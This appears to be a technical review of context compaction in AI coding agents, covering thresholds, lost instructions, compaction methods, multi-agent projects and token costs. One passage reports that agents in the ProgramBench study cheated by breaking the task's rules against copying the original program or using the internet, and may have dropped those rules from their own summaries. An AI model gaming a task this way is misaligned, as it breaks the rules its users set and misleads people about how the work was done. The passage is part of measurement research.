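Claude Code now compacts much earlier than it did a few months ago. In July 2026, Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026) put the automatic trigger at roughly 967,000 tokens for million-token models. By early December, the trigger was about 367,000 tokens on most of these models, according to documentation quoted in Raja's *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents* (2026). Users can choose another threshold, from 100,000 tokens upwards. The documentation's reason for the change is that compacting sooner makes later requests smaller, so long sessions use fewer tokens. Spletzer's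 *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (2026) also reads the change as a sign that Anthropic sees models do worse at large context sizes, but that is a user's inference.

Codex lets users set the compaction threshold and otherwise uses a default for each model, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. OpenAI does not publish the exact defaults. *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026) derives a figure of about 90% of the window, or around 900,000 tokens for GPT-5.4.

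What Codex keeps depends on the model's provider. With models from other companies, it asks the model for a handoff summary and keeps all the user's messages alongside it, according to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*. With OpenAI's own models, OpenAI's servers can compact the context and return an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward, sometimes with other items from the old context. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to read, so a user cannot check whether an instruction survived. Pi stores its summary as plain text, which the user can read.

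### What summaries lose

Suppose the developer with the online shop's rounding bug starts by telling the agent not to change `billing/tax.py`, because the auditors have approved it. The agent traces the error to `quantize_amount` in `money/rounding.py`. It first tries changing a global rounding setting, sees the currency tests fail, and undoes the change. After a compaction, the summary might read: "Totals are one cent low because a helper cuts off fractions. Next, fix the helper and run the tests."

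This summary has lost a path, a failed attempt and an instruction. The agent can find the path again with one search. Without a record of the failed attempt, the agent may repeat it and lose a few turns before the same tests fail. It cannot recover the instruction, because nothing in the project mentions it, and every test may still pass if the agent edits `billing/tax.py`.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the loss of instructions in summaries. They used ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. After summarizing, the OpenCode harness kept only the parts of the prompt that the summary restated. Claude Sonnet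 5 then checked which rules were missing from each summary.

The first summary of a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Part of the rise over a run is probably due to a change in which models are being averaged, since the GPT models compacted more often and so supplied more of the late summaries.

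Salle and colleagues saw cheating begin before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it. They suggest that the cheating may instead have led the agent to leave the rules out, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

Compaction loses less in real sessions, but it loses the same kind of text. Salle and colleagues took 44 Claude Code sessions from a public collection and used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, or about 75% as judged by a second model. They lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The study did not measure whether the agents went on to break the lost instructions.

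Older models may lose more. In *Lost in Compaction* (2026), which Salle and colleagues cite, constraints such as not deleting emails without confirmation survived compaction only about 17% of the time. The test used mostly open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting runs off at 100,000 tokens.

Codex keeps the user's messages word for word, which should prevent most of this loss and takes little space, since a typical request is tens of tokens long. In Claude Code, a user can put a lasting rule in the project's main instruction file, which the harness reloads after every compaction.

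### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Compaction often has little effect on whether an agent finishes a benchmark task. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks: ProgramBench; PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the code behind research papers; and PostTrainBench, in which they improve a small language model by further training. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not measurably change, and GPT-5.4 held up even in runs with 16 or more compactions. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

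None of the four alternatives tested clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the model doing the work. Saving the full history to a file where the agent could look things up did not help. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered PaperBench scores from 0.59 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.38 to 0.18 for GPT-5.3-Codex. With only two runs on each of three papers, these tests could miss moderate effects.

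Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the design of the benchmarks. The goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work is on disk, so after a compaction the agent can read its files to see where it was. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that compaction is safe in a session where the user keeps giving directions.

### CliffCompaction

When a session compacts repeatedly, each new summary draws partly on the last one, so a detail missing from one summary cannot be recovered from it later. In the ProgramBench test, the first summary kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had the same chance of keeping each rule, independently of the earlier ones, only 3% would survive ten summaries. The measured figure was 36%, so rules that survive one summary tend to survive the next, partly because some models are much better at keeping them.

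Errors can also accumulate from one summary to the next. If a summary states a guess about the bug as a fact, the model writing the next summary has no original text to check it against.

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, propose a method that never rewrites anything. It lets the history grow to a set threshold and then shortens it with fixed rules:

- The system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent turns stay unchanged.
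- Older tool outputs stay if they have at most 500 characters. The harness drops longer ones.
- Older commands shrink to a short signature, such as the tool's name and the file path, so the agent can repeat them.
- The agent's older reasoning keeps its first 300 characters.
- The harness throws away the shortened block from the previous compaction.

Compaction t produces a block Cₜ, and Lₜ is the new text since the previous compaction. The agent's context grows to Cₜ₋₁ + Lₜ, and the harness then computes Cₜ from Lₜ alone. Because each compaction starts from original text, cutting errors do not build up. However, almost everything disappears by the second compaction after it entered the history, including any instruction the user adds partway through, since only the first message is permanently protected.

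Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, using it in place of the harness's summarizing step. With the full history, the agent solved 59.2% of tasks at $0.40 each.

| Context limit | Summarization | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4%, $0.24 | 61.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

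The six-point lead at 16,000 tokens is much larger than the variation between runs, but the two-point gain over the full history is not. Summarization becomes expensive at 8,000 tokens because the harness has to keep generating new summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Code with the small model GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of tasks using CliffCompaction and 71.0% using its own compaction, at similar peak context sizes of about 45,000 tokens.

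The halved cost depends on the price of cached text. For the models in this test, cached text costs about a sixth to a fifth of the full price, while Yang and colleagues found no saving from shortening histories when it cost between 2.5% and 10% of the full price. Shortening the history also saves less on short runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 cost $0.19 per task with the full history and $0.17 with a 16,000-token limit, and its solve rate was two points lower with the limit.

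CliffCompaction's benefit is clearer when a run could not otherwise continue. KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors, and a single run on its hardest level can exceed a million tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 on 50 problems and measured the average speedup over a standard PyTorch version. Without compaction, 98% of runs filled the 256,000-token window before reaching 200 steps, half of them by step 99, and the average speedup was 1.30×. With CliffCompaction and a 128,000-token limit, the average speedup was 2.23× after 200 steps and 3.58× after 400.

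Other methods also let the agent continue for 400 steps.

| Method | Speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest turns continuously | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summarization | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Masking, then summarization | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| CliffCompaction | 3.58× | $8.32 |

Summarization came within 3% of CliffCompaction's speedup and cost slightly less. Any drift from summarizing earlier summaries did little harm here, probably because the best program so far was saved in a file and the agent could measure its speed again at any time.

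On SWE-bench Verified with a 16,000-token limit, Kimi K2.7 re-read files about 11 times per task with the full history, five more times with CliffCompaction and 2.4 more with summarization. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a fluent summary stops the agent from going back to the source, while an obvious gap prompts it to look. Another explanation is that the summaries contained what the agent needed. The two methods' solve rates, 71.3% and 70.3%, are too close to settle which explanation is right.

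### Notes and fresh sessions

Before the harness discards the history, an agent can also write down what the next stage of work needs. A progress file records what is finished, what remains and which approaches failed. Commits keep each working state of the code, with a message explaining the change. These notes record the state of a particular piece of work, unlike the overviews meant to help an agent find code, which were of little use in the earlier tests. The agent can reread them after any number of compactions, and a person can correct them.

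With good enough notes, the user can clear the history and start again from them, or a program can start a new agent for each task in a written plan. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, whose plan divides the project into tasks of one to four hours, each with a list of files and the tasks it depends on. Each task goes to a new agent along with its specification, the relevant parts of the plan, the output of the tasks it depends on, and any review comments from an earlier attempt.

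The quality of such a plan matters a great deal because a fresh agent knows little else about the project. In Carbowitz and Kumar's tests, having a person review the plan cut the defects left in the code from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. They evaluated their own system, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Each new session uses tokens to load the harness's standing text, about 12,800 tokens in Claude Code, and to read the notes and files. Raja, who runs about 15 Claude Code agents, compared the 20 calls after a compaction with the 20 calls after a fresh start, weighting each kind of token by its price. Agents that managed or tested a project used a median of 361,000 weighted tokens after a fresh start, 13% less than the 415,000 they used after a compaction. Agents that coordinated several projects used 425,000 either way.

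These figures leave out the handover. Raja estimates that writing the note uses about 35,000 weighted tokens. A compaction request uses 31,000 to 33,000 if the history is still in the cache and about 187,000 if it is not. The comparison is also based on only 42 fresh starts in the first group, against 1,110 compactions.

Raja then had one agent clear its history between tasks for a week. Its usage fell by 44% from the week before, but two similar agents that did not clear their histories fell by 37% and 25%, and other settings changed during the same week. Raja found no clear saving. Whether to start fresh therefore depends more on whether the next task needs the old history than on token cost.

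### Subagents and independent subtasks

When a subagent does a search, the files it reads stay out of the main agent's history. In the sample session in Anthropic's documentation, the main agent asks a subagent how the project handles session timeouts. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens. Together with the 80-token request, this adds 500 tokens to the main context.

The subagent also needs its own starting text, which is 3,790 tokens in this example. If cached text costs a tenth of the full price, keeping 5,600 tokens out of the main context saves the equivalent of 560 full-price tokens on every later call, so the savings cover the starting text after about seven calls. That count leaves out the built-in tool descriptions. If the provider had to process another 8,700 tokens for those, it would take more than 20 calls. Delegating a single short file read near the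 end of a session is therefore likely to cost more than it saves.

The main agent also cannot see what the subagent left out, and the handoff can fail, as it often did in the earlier code-question test.

Park and colleagues estimated how much text long runs carry from unrelated work. They had GPT-6 Luna label each turn of their benchmark runs with the earlier turns whose output it depended on. In the resulting graph of each run, independent subtasks, such as investigating two unrelated errors, formed separate paths. They then recalculated the runs as if each subtask's calls had contained only the history they depended on.

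This cut input tokens by 8% and cost by 2% in runs under 25,000 tokens, and by 33% and 30% in runs over 100,000 tokens. Longer runs gain more because they contain more independent work.

The figures describe an ideal separation made with hindsight. A working harness has to recognize where a subtask ends while the agent is still running, and a wrong guess removes text the agent needs. The calculation also assumes that the agent would have taken the same steps with less history, but Yang and colleagues' agents took different steps when their harness removed old output.

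### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic project that relied on files and fresh sessions. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000.

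A short script started a new session with the same prompt file whenever the previous one ended. Each session ran in a fresh container with its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and removed its claim.

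The repository kept information that a summary might have lost. The prompt file repeated the standing instructions in every session. Carlini told the agents to maintain detailed README and progress files, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Processing 12,800 tokens of standing text in each of 2,000 sessions would use about 26 million tokens, just over 1% of the input. The agents probably used many more tokens finding their way around, since Carlini notes that agents new to a large project spend significant time on this.

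Carlini also designed the test program to use little of the context window, printing at most a few lines and writing everything important to a log file. The word ERROR and the reason for each failure went on the same line, so that one grep would find both. The program calculated totals in advance so that the agents didn't have to recount results.

The agents could also lose hours running tests, so the test program had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% sample. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when a change broke something. Samples differed between agents, so together they covered more of the tests.

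Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files compiled by the agents' compiler, or in how they worked with the other files. Each agent could then work on different files.

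The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed in his review, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). But the code it generates runs more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one part of booting Linux on x86 processors. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones.

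Carlini did not try the same project with one long session and compaction, so the project shows that fresh sessions can work at this scale but not that they work better. A C compiler also suits the method unusually well, because public test suites define correct behaviour in detail and GCC can supply the right answer for any file. Few company codebases have such tests or a reference implementation, so an agent that starts from notes has less to check them against.

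## Do million-token windows remove the problem, and what do they cost?

A million-token window can hold the full history of nearly any benchmark run and most everyday sessions, so overflow is rarer. In the few tests that compare one model at several window sizes, larger windows have not clearly helped agents solve more tasks. Larger windows also let costs grow, because each call includes a charge for re-reading the agent's whole history.

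### Building a project from a description

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published case for large windows. In each of its 104 tasks, the agent gets an empty directory and a description, averaging about 18,800 tokens, of an existing Python library, and has to write the whole library. The benchmark then runs the result against the original project's tests, which the agent never sees, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

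| Model | Window, as the paper gives it | All projects | Up to 1,500 lines | 4,000 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | up to 1M | 39.9% | 55.3% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | up to 1M | 37.0% | 53.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1M or more | 34.2% | 44.9% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128K | 27.6% | 43.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | over 256K | 21.7% | 38.4% | 9.6% |

Models with windows of about a million tokens took all the top places. Ding and colleagues explain this by estimating that a run has to hold between 119,000 and 159,000 tokens: the description, 10,000 to 50,000 tokens of generated code, and about 90,000 tokens of history over 180 turns. That would strain a 128,000-token window but fit in a 200,000-token one, so by this estimate a typical run needs far less than a million.

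The ranking doesn't show how much window size matters, because the models also differ in training, skill and habits. GPT-5 averaged 78 turns per task against 182 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished, often because it had stopped to wait for a user's reply. A bigger window would not have changed that. If the window were the main reason for Claude's lead, the lead should grow with project size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28% higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on the smallest projects and 66% higher on the largest, but Claude Sonnet 4's lead barely changed, from 23% to 25%.

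Ding and colleagues call a large window necessary but not sufficient. They showed that it isn't sufficient, since some models with long windows did poorly, but they didn't test whether it is necessary, which would have meant running the same model with a smaller window. Something other than window size clearly held the agents back, because Claude Code's score with Sonnet 4.5 rose from 40.2% to 59.4% when it could see the tests while it worked.

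### One model with more or less room

Salle and colleagues ran the closest thing to a clean test above 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each performed about the same at every compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, although the highest threshold led to far fewer compactions than the lowest. The average per run fell from 4.9 to 0.7 for Opus 4.6 and from 15.1 to 2.0 for GPT-5.4.

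Those thresholds were only 16–38% of the two models' windows, so the test didn't directly measure what happens at a million tokens. But so few compactions remained at 380,000 tokens that a larger window could have removed few more. Older models may gain more from a large window, since GPT-5.3-Codex's scores began to decline after about eight compactions in a run.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with very small contexts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran on six sets of long tasks, first with the full history and then with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Whenever the context neared the limit, the model wrote a brief for its next steps and started again from that. The limits changed the success rate by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most extreme version, where the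 agent started a new context after every command, GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 82.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against 84.4% with its full history.

Much of this is because the runs were short. With the full history, GPT-5.6 Sol's median run on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 18,000 tokens and its longest at 173,000, so a million-token window could not have helped. Two other tests gave consistent results. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two set-ups around Qwen3.6, one of which sent the model less text per turn. The difference between them was largest with a 20,480-token window and closest to zero with a 262,144-token window, where fewer than 1% of tasks reached the limit. The window sizes were tested at different times, so other changes may have contributed. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide when to compact. The model solved 9.2 points more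 of SWE-bench Verified than before, and the improvement held both in a 16,000-token window and in a 256,000-token window that never overflowed. Some of that gain may come from the extra training in coding.

A large window also tempts people to put everything into the prompt. Belcak and colleagues tested this on seven sets of questions about long texts, some of which concerned code repositories. The model either received the whole input in its prompt or got the input as files and read what it needed through shell commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with the files in every setting, by 1 to 31 points. Some of the inputs are longer than a million tokens, so the largest gains may partly reflect text that did not fit in the window.

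A larger window has the most room to help in everyday use, where these tests provide the least evidence. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trace of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens. None of the tests above includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and none compares a 400,000-token window with a million-token one.

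### What one call costs

Providers charge different prices for different parts of a call. Park and colleagues write the price as

C = p_r × R + p_w × W + p_u × U + p_o × O

R is the number of tokens the provider reads from its cache, W the new tokens it processes and stores there, U the new tokens it processes without storing, and O the tokens the model writes. Each p is the price for that type of token. For Claude Opus 5.5, the paper's prices per million tokens are $0.22 for cached reads, $5.50 for new tokens stored in the cache, $4.40 for new tokens not stored, and $22 for output. These include a 10% surcharge for the cloud service that Park and colleagues used.

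In the first section's example, a 30,000-token build log arrived at turn 10 of a 100-turn run. Storing it costs 30,000 × $5.50 per million, or about $0.17. Each of the 90 later calls reads it again, for a total of 2.7 million cached tokens, which cost $0.59. The log therefore costs $0.76 in all, more than three-quarters of it for re-reading. Without a cache, those 90 readings would have cost nearly $12. With caching, the same log would cost $0.23 if it arrived at turn 90.

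The table applies the same prices to a whole run as it gets longer. It uses the first section's example, which starts at 15,000 tokens and adds 1,500 per call, and assumes that the model writes 300 of those 1,500.

| Calls | Context at the last call | Cached reads | New input | Output | Total | Share for cached reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88,500 | $0.55 | $0.49 | $0.33 | $1.37 | 40% |
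| 100 | 163,500 | $1.93 | $0.90 | $0.66 | $3.49 | 55% |
| 200 | 313,500 | $7.16 | $1.72 | $1.32 | $10.20 | 70% |
| 600 | 913,500 | $61.08 | $5.02 | $3.96 | $70.06 | 87% |

A session that nearly fills a million-token window costs $70. Six sessions of 100 calls each would cost $21, although some calls in each new session would go to exploring the project.

Park and colleagues measured the same pattern in real logs. As sessions grew, cached reads rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in their benchmark runs and from 30% to 73% in the public collections of everyday use. The cached price is low, but it applies to the entire context on every call. With Opus 5.5, a one-line grep costs about 2 cents at 100,000 tokens of context and 20 cents at 900,000, not counting the model's output.

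Estimates that ignore the cache, by contrast, are too high. Kumar and Pandey found that 98–99% of input tokens in their 600 published runs would come from a well-working cache, and that charging full price for all of them would overstate the cost about sevenfold. If the cache worked only 75% as well, the overstatement would fall to 2.4 times. Real caches miss, partly because providers delete stored text after a while. When a developer returns after a long break to a session with 913,500 tokens of history, the next call must store it all again, which costs about $5.

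### Turns or output size?

If re-reading accounts for most of the cost, an agent could save money by making fewer calls or by carrying less text in each. In Kumar and Pandey's runs, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost, and average output size explained 4%. They conclude that research on shortening output has focused on the smaller factor.

Kumar and Pandey acknowledge that much of the 84% is true by construction, because each turn adds its own cost to the total. They do count it as a real finding that cost grew faster than the number of turns (as turns to the power 1.23). But re-sending a growing history would produce this too. In the example above, doubling the run from 100 to 200 calls nearly triples the cost.

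Longer runs tend to have smaller outputs. Between the tenth of runs with the fewest turns and the tenth with the most, the median number of turns rose from 36 to 168 and the median cost rose sevenfold, while the median output size fell from 655 to 334 tokens. This hides part of the effect of output size on cost, because runs with large outputs tend to be short and cheap. Using output size together with the number of turns raises the explained variation in cost from 84% to 94.5%, which covers almost two-thirds of the variation that was still unexplained.

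A factor that explains 4% of the variation between runs can still make up much more than 4% of the bill. Tool output accounted for 66–74% of the growth in these runs' histories. If something takes up a similar share of every run, it explains little of the difference between them, however much it costs.

Shortening outputs still saves only a modest amount. Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of each run with long outputs shortened. Shortening every output above 200 tokens saved 11–19%. Shortening only those above 5,000 tokens saved almost nothing, and high thresholds raised the cost in two of the four groups of runs, because large outputs were rare and often arrived late. Even the ideal method mentioned earlier, which shrinks every output for free, would save only 48–60%.

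Reducing the number of turns cut costs substantially in one test and not at all in another. Park and colleagues tested two methods with GPT-6 Luna. One gave the agent a database of the files and their contents, which it could query instead of searching directory by directory. On 100 questions about a large document collection, the average run fell from 16.7 steps to 13.5 and the cost fell by 32%. The database also cut new input by 27%, so fewer turns explain only part of the saving. Their three methods of shortening the history saved 5–12%, but those were tested on coding tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Agents rarely queried the database on coding tasks, apparently because the models already knew those repositories.

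The second method was an instruction to Luna to issue independent commands together in one turn. On coding tasks, the average run fell from 32 steps to 26, but the cost rose by 2%. Luna issued 11% more commands, some apparently just to have something to batch, and the new input they brought in cost more than the shorter runs saved. A stronger model might follow the instruction more sensibly.

### When does a cheaper model pay for itself?

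A harness can have a cheaper model shorten an output so that the main model carries less. Let a be the cheap model's input price, b its output price, c the main model's price for cached text, and s the length of the summary as a share of the original. Leaving out the short instructions to the cheap model, Kumar and Pandey's rule is that this pays when

calls remaining > (a + s × b) / ((1 − s) × c)

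For a very short summary, the right-hand side reduces to a / c, the simpler rule given earlier for logs. At the example prices used there, this is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, so one remaining call is enough. Mistakenly using the main model's price for new input ($3.00) would give 0.05, which is ten times too low.

The rule does not depend on the length of the log, which affects how much money the summary saves or loses but not whether it saves money.

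The mistake about prices matters more when the second model is only somewhat cheaper. Suppose Opus 5.5 is the main model and the summary is a twentieth of the original's length. Summarizing with GPT-6 Luna, at $0.11 for input and $0.55 for output, recovers its cost after one call. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2.20 and $11, that takes 14 calls, even though its prices are half those of Opus.

The rule counts only the cost of re-reading the log later, so it applies when the main model reads the full log once before a summary replaces it. If the main model never reads the full log, the summary also saves the $0.17 it would cost to store a 30,000-token log. A summary by Sonnet would cost about $0.08, so it would save money immediately.

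Handing the cheaper model a whole turn is riskier. It has no cache of the conversation, so the entire history is billed at full price. Reading the history would cost ten times as much with Sonnet 5.5 as with Opus. The handoff saves money only if the cheaper model's input price is below the main model's cached price.

### Does a shorter history lower the bill?

The cost depends on the model, based on Belcak and colleagues' token counts and list prices. The table shows the cost of each full benchmark.

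| Benchmark and model | Full history | 48,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | $420 | $380 | $313 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | $168 | $186 | $203 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.5 | $327 | $259 | $185 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 Sol | $88 | $99 | $124 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | $88 | $115 | $90 |
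| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | $49 | $47 | $61 |

Opus 4.5 had much more re-reading to cut than GPT-5.6 Sol because its runs on the two SWE-bench sets were longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the 16,000-token limit saved GPT-5.6 Sol about $22 in cached reads, but the extra summaries and repeated work added $44 of output and $13 of new input.

The paper's main savings estimate is that providers could charge 2.2 to 8.8 times less for long tasks if they served only short contexts. This is based on tests of three open-weight models on rented hardware, where generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Longer contexts cost more because they need more memory and computation. Customers mostly don't see this difference, since the price per token is usually the same at any context length.

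Using fewer tokens doesn't guarantee a faster run either. Satish and colleagues tested 65 ways of shortening the history in nearly 35,000 runs. With Qwen3.5-35B on Terminal-Bench, some of them used a third as many tokens as the full history but took 20–80% longer. When the history was shortened also affected the cost. On SWE-bench, clearing old tool output only when the context passed a threshold cost 71% as much as never clearing it, while clearing it after every step cost 95% as much, with similar success.

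Park and colleagues put these effects into one formula. If a compaction removes D tokens and leaves L, with N calls still to come, the net saving is

p_r × N × D − (p_w × L + cost of writing the summary) − cost of any extra turns

Suppose an Opus 5.5 session compacts to 40,000 tokens, including a 5,000-token summary. If it started at 367,000 tokens, the compaction costs about $0.41 and saves 7 cents on each later call, so it pays for itself after six calls, or about ten if the agent needs ten extra calls to re-read files. If it started at 60,000 tokens, the compaction costs $0.34 and saves less than half a cent per call, so it takes nearly 80 calls to pay for itself. This is probably why shortening the history so often loses money on benchmarks, which have short runs, but can still save money in a long working session.

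Their own tests support this. They combined several methods, one of which removes old lines only when a small model predicts that the formula will give a positive result. Across coding and document tasks, the combination cut the cost by 7% for runs that used under 100,000 total tokens and by 33% for runs that used over a million, but the agents solved about 3% fewer tasks.

A developer can also spend the savings on more attempts. In *CliffCompaction*'s tests, running several compacted attempts at each Terminal-Bench task in parallel raised the success rate by over 10 points for less than the cost of two full-history runs.

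### Why some users compact at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens

Spletzer, whose post on Claude Code's new default appeared earlier, tries to keep every session under 200,000 tokens, the limit before million-token windows arrived. Spletzer budgets 400,000 tokens and leaves the rest of the window as headroom for an occasional giant log or long investigation, and would rather split the work into small tasks than trigger compaction at all. The post contains no measurements, but the prices above support much of this approach. At 400,000 tokens, each Opus 5.5 call costs about 9 cents in cached reads alone.

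For the GPT models in Park and colleagues' price list, OpenAI charges double for input and one and a half times as much for output when a call has more than 272,000 input tokens. With GPT-6.1 Sol, re-reading 270,000 cached tokens costs 3 cents, and re-reading 280,000 costs 6 cents. A user who compacts the context just before it passes 272,000 tokens avoids the surcharge.

The other reason to compact early is accuracy, since models tend to do worse on long inputs well before the window is full. How far this applies to the newest models at 400,000 tokens is unknown. But compacting early means more summaries, and each one may lose one of the user's instructions. Someone who steers the agent closely therefore has a reason to let the context grow further.

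## How many failures are really due to running out of context?

Several studies have sorted failed agent runs by cause, and in most of them, few runs failed because the context window was full. The share depends on the model, the limits on each run and what the researchers count as a context problem. These counts miss runs in which the agent overlooked a fact in its context.

### SWE-bench Pro's count

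The highest figures for context overflow come from Deng and colleagues, who analyzed the failed runs of six models on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and picked one cause from a list. They chose 20 turns because the resulting labels matched human judgments better than labels based on 10 or 40 turns. The harness stopped any run that reached 50 turns or $2.

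The table gives each cause as a share of all the model's failed runs, calculated from the paper's counts. "Endless reading" means the agent kept reading and searching files without ever starting a fix.

| Model | Failed runs | Context overflow | Endless reading | Misused tools | Submitted a bad patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 32.1% | 18.9% | 4.9% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 7.4% | 0.9% | 17.6% | 74.2% |
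| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 712 | 6.7% | 1.0% | 39.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 | 541 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 643 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 0% | 0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |

Overflow and endless reading together account for half of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, but for 11% or less of any other model's. These figures are rough. The paper's own discussion gives Sonnet 4 35.6% for overflow and 17.0% for endless reading, and GPT-4o is listed with 789 failures although the set has only 731 tasks.

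Some runs labelled as overflow probably never filled the window. An agent would have to add about 20,000 tokens per turn to fill Gemini 2.5 Pro's million-token window in 50 turns, yet 48 of that model's runs got this label. Sonnet 4's standard 200,000-token window would fill in 50 turns at about 3,700 tokens per turn, which is possible but roughly three times the growth in everyday sessions.

The spending limit seems to have mattered more. Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks under the $2 limit and 42.7% in the paper's main results, which have the same 50-turn limit but no stated cost limit. The difference is about 180 tasks, or 30% of those it failed under the $2 limit. GPT-5's score rose from 25.9% to 41.8%. A higher spending limit would not have helped a run that had already filled its context window, so many of these failures were probably due to the budget, unless something else changed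 between the two sets of runs.

### After the agent finds the right file

An agent that never opens the code it needs may have run out of context or searched badly. If it edits the right files and still fails, running out of context is a less likely explanation. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents' patches with the reference fixes. In 72–81% of failures, the patch changed every file that the reference fix changed.

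That range holds only for SWE-bench Lite, an older set of 300 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 59–67%, so a third or more of the failed patches missed at least one file. Wang and colleagues, who designed Ledger, quote the higher range without saying that it applies only to Lite. They conclude that failed runs spend their extra steps going back over what the agent has already covered. The patches cannot show that, because they record only what the agent changed.

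*Coherence Collapse* uses 16,758 runs of seven models in three harnesses and sorts failures by how far the agent got. It checks, in order, whether the agent opened at least half of the files that the reference fix changed, saw at least half of the changed functions, and edited at least half of those functions. A run that passes all three checks and still fails counts as a failure of edit quality. The table shows GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent.

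| Where the run went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Did not open the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but missed the functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Saw the functions but edited the wrong place | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions incorrectly | 68.1% | 31.2% |

PolyBench Verified has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Searching and reading account for 60% of GPT-5's failures there, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven models, the shares are 72% and 28%. The common finding that agents fail after reaching the right code therefore holds for the dozen well-known Python projects in SWE-bench Verified but may not hold elsewhere.

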